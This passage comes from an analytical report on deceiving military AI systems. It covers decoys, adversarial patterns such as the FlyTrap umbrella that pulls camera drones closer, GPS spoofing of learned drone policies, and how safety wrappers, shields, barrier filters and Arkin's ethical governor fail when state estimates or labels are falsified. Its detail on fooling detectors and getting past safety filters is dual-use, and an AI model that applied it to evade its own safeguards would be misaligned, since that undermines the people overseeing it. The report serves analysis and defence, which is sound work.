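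The decoys work because they cost far less than the missiles fired at them. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500, and with a long-range decoy of its own.

These decoys deceive radars and whoever interprets the radar picture, and no public account mentions a learned policy. A crew that shoots down a Gerbera hasn't exceeded its authority, because a Gerbera is still an enemy aircraft.

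Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and has since founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He argues that armies should now try to deceive the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the enemy commander. But his example is about deceiving people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to hold a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. Maurin says he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it. He also expects a system trained on confirmed decoys to learn to label them, so a new decoy may work only for a while.

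### Tires on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, observers noticed that Russia had laid tires on the bombers at its Engels-2 air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying in September 2024 that with tires on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane."

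Moore's quoted words describe recognition networks in general, as an example in a talk about keeping AI models up to date, and don't mention any missile that missed. They fall short of the headline's claim that the US confirmed Russia wanted to confuse missile seekers. Some missiles Ukraine had at the time, such as Storm Shadow, use an infrared seeker that compares its picture with a stored library of targets. If tires made one of those miss, they fooled a conventional seeker. Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, most likely to draw weapons away from the real ones. If either trick works, the weapon misses or is wasted.

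Moore's main concern was how fast the other side can adapt. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained, because if a fix takes six months, the enemy can swap the tires for something else the next day. RAND's report estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks. A decoy's value depends largely on how long the fix takes, as the value of an attack did when attackers and defenders took turns with KataGo. Decoys can also fail from the start. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned that an enemy's algorithms would immediately reject an inflatable F-35 unless it also imitated a real one's signature and pattern of activity.

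### Hidden people and a turtle that looked like a rifle

US Marines once defeated a recognition system with much less effort. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts the episode as an official at the research agency DARPA remembered it. Engineers spent six days training a test robot to detect people while Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two crept up under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The detector had learned to recognize people mainly as figures walking upright. This anecdote doesn't provide an error rate, and today's detectors have far more training data.

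Evidence about hiding from detectors is relevant to breaking engagement limits because some limits depend on detection. If a drone must not attack while civilians are near its target, it has to find the civilians first, and a detector that misses a person under a box would let the attack go ahead. An enemy would have to conceal the people the limit protects, though, since a weapon that sees no target holds its fire.

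Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues produced the opposite error in the laboratory, making a recognition network mistake a harmless object for a weapon. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), they 3D-printed a turtle that the network labelled a rifle in most of their photographs of it. They had full access to the network, and the turtle was small and close to the camera. There is no public record of an enemy doing the same to an armed drone.

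An enemy may sometimes get the access it needs to a drone's software from the wreckage. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could read the object-recognition software on the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because nobody had encrypted it. Someone who knows what the software detects has less to guess when building a decoy.

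### An umbrella that draws drones closer

The best experiment with a physical object is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a person being followed by a camera drone could pull it closer by opening an umbrella with a specially designed pattern.

In the usual design, a recognition network draws a box around the person in each frame. A hand-written rule then moves the drone so that the box stays the same size. This works because a person looks half as tall from twice as far away. If something makes the network draw a smaller box, the rule responds as if the person had walked off, and the drone flies forward until the box is back to its old size:

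new distance = old distance × (height of the shrunken box ÷ height of the original box).

A box that shrinks to half its height brings a drone from 12 metres to six.

The researchers began with four published tracking networks that they could inspect in full. On recorded video, the most effective version of the attack succeeded in 54% of frames, averaged across the networks and across looser and stricter definitions of success. An umbrella with a plain photograph of the same person succeeded in 36%. When both the person and the place were new, the attack's success rate fell to 34% and the plain photograph's to 13%. The attack therefore didn't require knowing in advance where the drone would appear, though knowing helped.

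They then ran a physical test in which someone carried the drone toward the umbrella by hand, for safety, until the box regained its original size. They did seven runs with each network, starting six to 12 metres away. With two of the networks, the most effective version brought the drone within half a metre every time, while a simpler version never got it that close. The researchers also report that every run ended within nine metres, the range of a net gun, but this means less because some runs started closer than that.

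Finally, they flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. Only one of their umbrellas worked on these drones. The table shows where the flights ended.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (a crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
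| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

Ten flights are too few to measure these rates precisely. Six successes in ten would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The cause is clearer, at least for the DJI Mini 4 Pro, because the researchers recorded its controller's screen and saw the tracking box shrink onto a small part of the umbrella. They suspect the two lighter drones crashed because neither has the more advanced model's check on the tracker.

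Xie and colleagues also tried three published methods for detecting false tracking. The first raised an alarm in 61% of attacked cases and under 1% of normal ones, but it caught under 3% of attacks after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. The second still raised an alarm in 52% of attacked cases after a redesign, but it also did so in 66% of cases when the person held an ordinary umbrella, so an operator would have learned to ignore it. The third missed the attack at every sensitivity setting they tried. These defences failed much as KataGo's did, against an attacker who knew about them and could adapt the attack after they were in place.

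The umbrella caused a recognition network to make an error, and the distance rule then worked as its programmers intended. Neither is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, as far as outsiders can tell for the commercial models. Still, the experiment shows that a physical object can make real drones come closer than their set distance, and that distance is more like an engagement limit than anything in RAND's field test with the Jeep.

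Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for weapons. The operator had already chosen whom the drone should follow, and the umbrella never made it switch to somebody else. The effect was also reliable only up to about 20 metres, with signs that it might extend to 30 or 40. This fits RAND's finding that printed patterns stopped working beyond about 30 metres. The researchers suggest that people could use the technique to capture a drone that is stalking them, but it draws the drone closer, which would be dangerous if the drone carried explosives.

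### How a receiver arrives at a false position

An object can deceive a camera only if the camera sees it clearly, but satellite navigation can be deceived from much further away because it relies on weak radio signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. Each signal carries the satellite's position and the time it was sent. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and it needs distances to at least four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. An error of one millionth of a second in a travel time changes the distance by 300 metres.

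Jamming drowns these signals in noise, so the receiver detects that it has lost its position. A drone may then continue on its motion sensors, whose errors grow as it flies. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations whose timing is slightly wrong. The receiver still calculates a position and reports no fault, but the position is wrong. If the calculated position is one kilometre east of the real one, a drone ordered to fly to certain coordinates will end up one kilometre west of them, while its log shows that it reached them. An area limit that relies on the same receiver would be off by the same kilometre.

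Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. Cheap long-range drones often lack them.

### Drones that crossed into the Baltic states

On 7 May 2026 two drones flew out of Russian airspace into Latvia and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks and hurting nobody. Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Ukraine had launched them at targets in Russia, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). By the US definition this was an unintended engagement. It is also the clearest public case of armed drones striking far outside their intended area while an enemy was, by one side's account, interfering with their navigation.

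That account comes from Ukraine. Sybiha blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia reroutes drones toward Europe, but in the quoted words Sybiha accuses Russia only of turning the drones away from their targets, which any defender would try to do, and not of choosing to send them to Latvia. Jamming alone could have had the same result if the drones then drifted across the border. Ukraine also has an obvious reason to blame Russia for damage that Ukrainian weapons did to an ally. It is well established that the drones were Ukrainian and that they caused damage. Russian interference is plausible and officially alleged, but a deliberate Russian strike on Latvia using Ukrainian drones remains unproven.

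Latvia has given a similar explanation in at least one other case, after NATO fighters shot down a drone near the town of Balvi in August. Latvia's armed forces said Russian electronic warfare had caused the drone to enter the country, according to Radio Svoboda's *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією* (2026). In June, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's *Маємо свої плани* (2026) had described Russian interference only as a possible cause of such flights.

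By then, warning apps in the Baltic states were going off almost daily, according to Tricarico (2026) in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. A drone that strays during an attack may have been jammed or spoofed, or it may have malfunctioned, and the timing doesn't show which. Sometimes officials don't know whose drone it was. After one briefly entered Latvia on 27 November, the military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder's origin, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

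Governments can also use electronic warfare as an excuse. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones, many of them Gerbera decoys, entered Poland. Belarus's military said electronic warfare had put drones off course, but Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called the incursion deliberate. If he was right, the operators sent the drones into Poland and no false signals misled them.

Where electronic warfare did cause a crossing, it most likely affected the navigation unit. Long-range attack drones generally fly to coordinates that people set before launch, and none of these official statements mentions a learned policy. The cases therefore support a broad conclusion about weapons that rely on satellite signals, whatever software steers them. They can't show whether a learned policy would perform better or worse than other software when given the same false position.

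### Spoofing a learned navigation policy

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), of Cranfield University in Britain, tested learned policies against false position data in simulation. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* describes a simulated civilian drone that has to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. The drone gets its own position from satellite navigation and the positions of the other aircraft from their radio broadcasts. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets how strongly the drone steers toward its goal and away from obstacles.

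The researchers compared an unhardened policy, several policies hardened by existing methods and one hardened by their own. Their method trains a policy on increasingly strong false inputs while limiting how much the errors in its predictions of future reward change between stages. None of the policies encountered spoofing in training. The researchers then tested them against two kinds of spoofing, with each test consisting of 100 simulated flights of up to 500 steps each.

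In one kind of attack, the false position was off by a constant amount for the whole flight. The new policy reached its destination in 99% to 100% of these flights. The best of the other hardened policies reached it in only about 20% to 24%, and three of them almost never did. The unhardened policy did better than the other hardened ones but far worse than the new one, which is another sign that training against one attack can fail to help against a different one. In the failed flights, the drone ran out of steps, and the researchers caution against reading this as a collision.

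In the other kind of spoofing, the false position changed with the surroundings so that the drone seemed to have more room around it than it did. Most policies still reached the destination but took longer. The new policy's median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than that of the best hardened alternative. By contrast, a constant error usually prevented all but the new policy from arriving in time.

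For a weapon, an error in a drone's calculated clearance is more worrying than a longer flight, because a required clearance works much like an engagement limit. Panda and colleagues also compared the smallest clearance each drone calculated with the smallest it actually had. Several of the hardened policies had large gaps between the two, and the new policy had the smallest. With a large gap, a drone could pass too close to something, reach its destination and record a safe flight.

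Another test comes closer to counting violations. With a constant position error and eight moving obstacles, the researchers' original policy came too close to obstacles more often, on average, than their adapted versions did. This suggests that training affects how often a false position leads to a dangerous approach, not only how long the flight takes.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, tried a different defence in a similar simulation. Their drone carries several policies and keeps switching to whichever seems least disturbed by the current attack. They spoofed its position to try to lengthen its route, which could expose a real drone to hijackers for longer. The switching drone stayed close to its intended path, while policies with a fixed defence overcorrected and earned less reward. They counted conflicts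 with obstacles only under a different attack, which altered the policy's inputs directly. The spoofing test therefore measures efficiency and provides little evidence about safety.

Both studies simulate civilian traffic, with no weapon, target or forbidden area. They compare only learned policies, so they can't show whether a hand-written navigator would have done better. Panda and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simulated environment and the attacks they tried.

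Training is also limited as a defence. If a false signal shifts the calculated position and the drone has no other information about its location, even a perfect policy can't work out the size of the error. It can only keep a safety margin or avoid overreacting. Finding the error takes a second source of information, and existing anti-spoofing defences often compare satellite navigation with motion sensors and cameras, or check that the signal is authentic. Engineers have also built safety filters that account for false sensor data.

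Russia has begun to fit its Geran attack drones with such a second source. The drones can now navigate by comparing the terrain below with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). They are therefore harder for Ukraine to divert with radio signals and less likely to stray into a neighbouring country. But clouds, snow or a changed landscape could cause them to misidentify the ground without any enemy involvement.

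## What do safety wrappers guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A learned policy can still propose a forbidden action, whatever penalties or allowance it was trained under, and a safety wrapper is meant to stop the weapon from carrying it out. The wrapper works the same way regardless of why the policy proposed the action, so an enemy that confuses the policy by flying strangely would gain little if the wrapper reliably blocked the result. But the wrapper needs data on the weapon's position and surroundings, which often comes from the same sensors the policy uses.

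### From proposal to action

A wrapper on the guard drone over the fenced yard would repeat four steps many times a second:

1. It reads the state estimate, which includes the drone's position and speed.
2. It receives the movement that the policy proposes.
3. It uses a model of the drone's motion to predict where that movement would lead.
4. If the drone would stay inside the fence and still be able to remain there afterwards, the wrapper passes the movement unchanged. Otherwise it alters the movement or replaces it.

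The second condition in step 4 matters because a drone can reach a point where it can't avoid crossing the fence, even though it hasn't yet broken any rule. Suppose it is 60 metres inside the fence and flying straight towards the fence at 30 metres a second. If its only way to avoid crossing is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. An action that breaks no limit now can make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A wrapper therefore has to keep the drone inside a smaller region, from which it can always stop in time.

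The main advantage of this design is that engineers only have to verify the wrapper. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. An armed force could keep the same wrapper while retraining a drone's policy after every attack, as KataGo's developer did with that Go program. Hobbs and colleagues add that a wrapper should increase confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not substitute for a trustworthy controller.

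### Shields and barriers

A shield enforces rules, such as "never release a munition outside the area," that engineers write in a logic precise enough for a computer to check. Software works out which actions could lead to a breach in each situation, and the shield removes them from the policy's options. The hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early worked much like this. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers also use shields during training, so that the policy can learn by trial and error without carrying out the forbidden actions. Shields suit problems with distinct choices, such as whether to release a munition. They are harder to build for flight, where position and speed vary continuously and nobody can list every situation.

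A barrier function deals with continuous movement by giving each state a number, h, that is positive inside the limit, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the guard drone, h could be the distance to the fence minus the distance the drone needs to stop. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, give the condition for a controller that acts at regular intervals:

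h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −γ(h(current state)) + ε.

Under this condition, the drone may use up only part of its remaining margin in one step, and the amount shrinks as the margin shrinks. The function γ sets that amount, from which a small reserve, ε, is subtracted to cover what happens between checks. If γ allows a fifth of the margin and ε is half a metre, a drone with 100 metres left may use up 19.5 metres in the next step. With 10 metres left it may use up 1.5, and with 2.5 metres left it may not get any closer.

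A safety filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy this inequality. If the policy proposes a movement that uses up 5 metres of a 10-metre margin, the filter substitutes one that uses up 1.5 metres, and the drone keeps chasing the intruder but more slowly.

### Switching to a backup

Engineers can also pair the policy with a backup controller, a simple program that they have tested thoroughly. Before passing an action, the wrapper simulates what would happen if the backup took over right after it. If the backup could still reach a safe condition, the action goes through. To reach that condition, a small helicopter drone can stop and hover, while an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, might circle. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three versions of this method by when each does not override the original controller.

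The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US F-16s is a well-documented safety wrapper in service, though it guards against human pilots' errors. It continually predicts the path the jet would take in an automatic recovery. When that path would come within a buffer of the terrain on a stored map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

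Its designers ranked preventing collisions last among their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That order made sense, since one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. It therefore acts very late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and the designers concluded that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare wouldn't bother pilots. The system also stays inactive if a part it depends on has failed, which is sensible when a pilot is there to fly the jet. A weapon with nobody aboard should instead hold fire if part of its wrapper fails.

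### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler kind of backup on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. Their wrapper, Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly but mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

action = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

λ is close to zero far from any limit and reaches one at the edge of the safe region. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from a boundary without changing its altitude.

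Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios, often with instructions to break the limits. The jet had to stay on one side of an invisible boundary and between 0.2 and 4 g. In the altitude test, it also had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits. The jet never crossed the boundary or left its permitted altitude range, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g.

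This is good evidence that a wrapper can overrule bad commands on a fast aircraft. A pilot trying to cross a boundary is a fair stand-in for a policy that an enemy has confused, and may be a harder test. But 14 scenarios cover few of the ways to approach a limit. The pilot also challenged the wrapper only through commands, which it was built to correct, and nobody interfered with the jet's sensors.

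### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

A wrapper can guarantee that the system will stay within its limits only if the state estimate and the motion model are right, a safe action still exists, and the limit can be expressed in terms of what the sensors measure.

The assumption most exposed to an enemy is that the state estimate is accurate. Suppose a commander confines a weapon to within 5,000 metres of a point. The wrapper adds a 50-metre buffer, so it stops the weapon at a calculated distance of 4,950 metres. If a false signal shifts the calculated position 400 metres toward the centre, the weapon can fly 5,350 metres out, 350 metres beyond its limit, while its software calculates 4,950. Every check still passes, and the log shows 50 metres to spare.

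A 400-metre buffer would have covered this error, but it would have taken up about 15% of the permitted area, compared with 2% for the 50-metre buffer. If the position could be wrong by five kilometres, the buffer would take up the whole area. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how wrong the estimate can be, and a reason to believe that the limit holds under attack. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, observe that most work on safety filters assumes perfect information about the system's state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that the estimate must be up to date. At 50 metres a second, a reading that is a fifth of a second old is off by ten metres.

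The small g violations on the X-62A came from the wrapper's simplified model of motion. Singletary and colleagues treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind. In their model, keeping the commanded g within the limit also kept the real g within it, but the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way and overshot. They say an extra margin or a more detailed model would fix this. A larger mismatch can be more serious. According to Hobbs and colleagues, guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. A drone with a damaged wing, for example, may turn more slowly than its wrapper predicts.

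Whether a safe action exists depends on what the limit restricts. If it restricts firing, one nearly always exists, because the weapon can hold fire. After release, the wrapper may be unable to do anything, since a falling bomb can't turn back. It therefore has to predict before release where the munition will land and what will be there when it arrives. Limits on movement can conflict, as when a drone is trapped between a boundary and an aircraft it must avoid. *Physical AI* says a filter needs a fallback for when its calculation fails.

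### Which limits can a wrapper check?

The fourth assumption separates the engagement limits a wrapper can enforce well from those it can barely enforce. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to enforce.

| Limit | What the wrapper must establish | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shots | How many munitions it has released | A broken counter |
| Time window | What time it is | A wrong clock, especially one set by satellite signals |
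| Area | Where the weapon and its target are | A false position |
| Target class | What kind of object the target is | A decoy, a disguise or an unfamiliar object |
| Civilian status or surrender | Who a person is, or what they intend | All of these, and the lack of any visible sign |

Checking the first three takes only arithmetic once the weapon has accurate numbers. An enemy has almost no way to alter the weapon's count of its releases from outside, and the weapon can carry its own clock. An enemy can interfere more easily with the weapon's position reading, but a second navigation source can reveal an error.

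A wrapper can't reliably enforce a limit on target class unless targets are recognized correctly. Even if it compares each label with its list without error, a wrong label defeats the check. If the policy and the wrapper get their labels from the same recognition network, a decoy that fools one also fools the other, and the wrapper's check adds no protection. Giving the wrapper a separate sensor would help more than making its rule stricter.

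Surrender and civilian status are the hardest to detect because they aren't physical properties. A camera can record raised hands or a missing uniform, but someone or something has to interpret them. An engineer can write "do not attack a person who has surrendered" in formal logic without giving the weapon any way to tell when the rule applies.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues ran into this problem in 2009 when they designed a wrapper for lethal force, which they called an ethical governor after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. The governor sits between a robot's decision-making software and its weapons, and checks every proposed use of force against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement.

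The software turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility." It then checks these statements against two sets of written rules, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's orders. One of them forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The obligations come from the mission's orders and require force in certain circumstances. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it holds fire by default. If firing is allowed, another component looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least damage to its surroundings. Arkin's group built a prototype in a simulator.

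This default protects against a policy that fires too readily. It also means an enemy could keep the robot from firing by parking a missile launcher beside a museum. The robot would fail its mission but stay within its engagement limits.

The weakness is in the statements that the rules work on. Each potential target is given a class, such as combatant, and a level of certainty that must exceed a threshold set for the mission. The designers explicitly assumed that accurate identification would become possible. The threshold stops the robot from acting on a doubtful identification, but a good decoy or disguise produces a wrong identification with high certainty. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same objection without assuming any deception. It argues that even people find it extremely hard to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians, so it is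 unclear what would ensure that the governor classifies them correctly.

Later designs have improved the reasoning more than the evidence it uses. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the line from Arkin's governor to methods for formally verifying such decisions, and then to newer systems such as GRACE, which combine learned risk estimates with written obligations. A proof that a governor always applies its rules correctly doesn't establish whether the person in the picture is a soldier. *Mechanical Conscience* also points out that governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system's behaviour has strayed. Such a total might expose a series of borderline strikes that each passed individually, but it would miss a false position that made every strike look proper.

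### Planning against the worst opponent

The fence doesn't move, but some limits concern things that do, such as a minimum distance from a crewed aircraft. To enforce one, a wrapper has to predict what the other aircraft will do, which gives an enemy's maneuvers a way to matter again. A worst-case filter deals with this by assuming that the opponent will always make the most harmful move available. *Human-AI Safety* traces the approach to the theory of dynamic games that Rufus Isaacs worked on in the 1950s. Rober and colleagues use a version that gives each situation a value:

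V(now) = min{ margin now, max over own actions of [ min over opponent's moves of V(next) ] }.

The margin is how far the system is from breaking its limit. The formula sets the value to the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin that will follow if the system acts as well as it can and the opponent does as much harm as it can. A computer calculates the values by working backwards from the end of a long sequence of moves. If the value is zero or more, the system can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does. The filter passes an action only if the value would stay at zero or more against every possible reply, and otherwise substitutes the best defensive action.

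A worst-case filter is computed from the engagement limit itself, whereas PATROL's guarantee covers only a policy's score. If the filter's assumptions hold, no adversarial policy, however well prepared, can force a violation by moving.

A filter that guarantees safety against the worst another aircraft might do has to be more cautious. Suppose a drone flying at 40 metres a second must stay at least 30 metres from another aircraft and needs three seconds to turn away, during which it keeps closing at full speed. If the other aircraft hovers, the drone covers 120 metres during the turn, so it must start turning 150 metres away. If the other aircraft might rush toward it at the same speed, the gap could shrink by 240 metres, so the drone must start turning at 270. The area it has to avoid more than triples, even if the other aircraft never intends to approach. If the other aircraft can outrun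 the drone, it can eventually catch up from any starting distance, so no filter can guarantee the separation indefinitely.

Even filters designed without assuming an opponent can be too restrictive. Singletary and colleagues found that their wrapper on the X-62A began to intervene well above the altitude floor. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of filters that assist human racing drivers, describes attempts to make filters less restrictive by adjusting them as the robot learns how a nearby person behaves. This is riskier with an enemy, who can behave predictably for a while and then change behavior.

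The computation also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation, because the usual method divides each quantity into steps and calculates a value for every combination. Rober and colleagues demonstrate their filter on a taxiing aircraft described by three numbers. With 100 steps for each, that makes a million combinations. Singletary and colleagues' simplified model of the F-16 has eight numbers, which would make 10¹⁶ combinations, and a table covering two such jets would need 10³². Engineers can simplify the model, but that makes the assumption about motion less accurate. They can also have a neural network approximate the table, but that puts a learned component back inside the part they wanted to prove safe.

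### Learned policies on the X-62A

Learned policies have also flown the X-62A in mock air combat, with several layers of protection around them. In December 2022, AI agents flew it 12 times against simulated opponents while staying within real airspace boundaries, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. By September 2023 the jet was dogfighting a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

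The agents had learned from rewards in billions of simulated runs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Without that rule, training gave the agents no incentive to avoid overloading it. The team added one before the live flights.

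In flight, the main automatic protection was a system of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The test school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the team left this system unchanged when it put "completely unproven robots" in control. The safety pilots could also disengage the AI. The flights also followed training rules, the norms human pilots observe to keep mock combat from becoming dangerous.

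The test school's commandant said there were no violations of the training rules, The Debrief reports, and Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video to the same effect. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. These statements don't include how often the automatic trips intervened, if at all. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the policies stayed within the limits on their own or only because the older system intervened.

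In the public accounts of the flights, opponents flew to win or to set up a test, and none of the accounts mentions an adversary trained to make the policy fail. The limits concerned safe flying, and no account reports a test of limits on whom or what the jet may attack. Officials told Defense One that gaps remained between simulated and real tests and that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team hadn't expected (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). Lockheed Martin has since used the jet to try out software that monitors whether agents perform in the air as they did in simulation (*Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, The Aviationist, 2026).

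*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a barrier-function wrapper with a learned policy in a simulation of the X-62A. The policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given height, heading and speed, and the wrapper is meant to keep the aircraft inside its area and clear of other aircraft. Holding a course is far easier than dogfighting and gives an opponent much less to exploit.

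Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the Air Force tested safety rules on the X-62A meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but it gives no results for the rules. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that in a parallel programme that month, an AI agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor. When an aircraft steers by its own sensors, a wrapper that must keep it away from other aircraft may have to rely on those sensors too.

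## Have safety wrappers held when attacked?

The X-62A's pilot challenged its wrapper only with bad commands. Other researchers have attacked the assumptions behind a wrapper's guarantee more directly, mostly in simulation or on small drones and walking robots. The wrappers generally held against attacks their designers had allowed for, such as one false reading out of eight, but several failed when something happened that their design didn't cover. None of these tests involved a limit on the use of force.

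### False sensor data

An ordinary safety filter relies on a single state estimate. A secure safety filter allows for the possibility that an attacker controls some of the sensors, without knowing which ones. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, built one for a drone. It works in five steps:

1. It collects the sensor readings and commands from the last few moments.
2. It leaves out one set of sensors that might be compromised and checks whether the remaining readings fit together, given how the drone moves.
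3. If they do, it calculates the drone's present state from them and adds that state to a list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other set that might be compromised.
5. It chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition from every state on the list.

One of the sets left out must include all the compromised sensors, so the list always covers the true state, within ordinary measurement noise. The filter therefore doesn't need to identify which sensors are compromised. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the drone and supplies any values it likes, as long as it controls no more sensors than the designers allowed for and doesn't change which ones it controls.

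Suppose one of the guard drone's receivers puts it 40 metres from the east fence and another puts it 5 metres away. If the drone may cover up to a fifth of its distance to the fence in one step, the first reading allows it to move 8 metres east and the second allows 1 metre. The filter allows 1 metre. The table shows how the guarantee depends on the number of receivers when one of them may be giving a false reading.

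| Position receivers | What the filter can work out | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One | The drone could be anywhere | Nothing |
| Two | At most two possible positions, one of them true | Safety, if some action is safe from both |
| Three | The true position | Safety |

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, proved the general rule for systems whose motion follows linear equations. When an attacker can control s sensors, the list of possible states is finite if the readings would still determine the state with any s sensors removed. If they would still determine it with any 2s removed, only the true state remains. If removing some set of s sensors would leave the state undetermined, an attack can be undetectable and leave infinitely many possible states.

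Only the quantities that the limit restricts need the higher level of redundancy. A drone that must stay south of a line needs three north–south sensors to withstand one false reading, but two east–west sensors are enough.

Tan and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear motion and tested it on a simulated vehicle with two of its five sensors spoofed. Without the secure filter, the vehicle drove out of the permitted strip while the spoofed readings showed a believable path inside it. The filter kept the vehicle inside. The vehicle had only the lower level of redundancy, so the guarantee depended on a safe action being available at every step.

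In the drone tests, Tan and colleagues had a quadcopter fly repeatedly around a square area and altered one of its position readings in four ways. The table shows the results with an ordinary safety filter.

| Change to the reading | In simulation | In real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one value | Left the area | Left the area |
| Scaled down | Left the area | Left the area |
| Shifted by a constant | Stayed inside | Left the area |
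| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |

The shift was larger in the real flights and the area was smaller, which probably explains the difference. Once the secure filter was on, the drone re-entered the area at the point where it had left and continued its route. After the shift, it kept further from one edge than it needed to.

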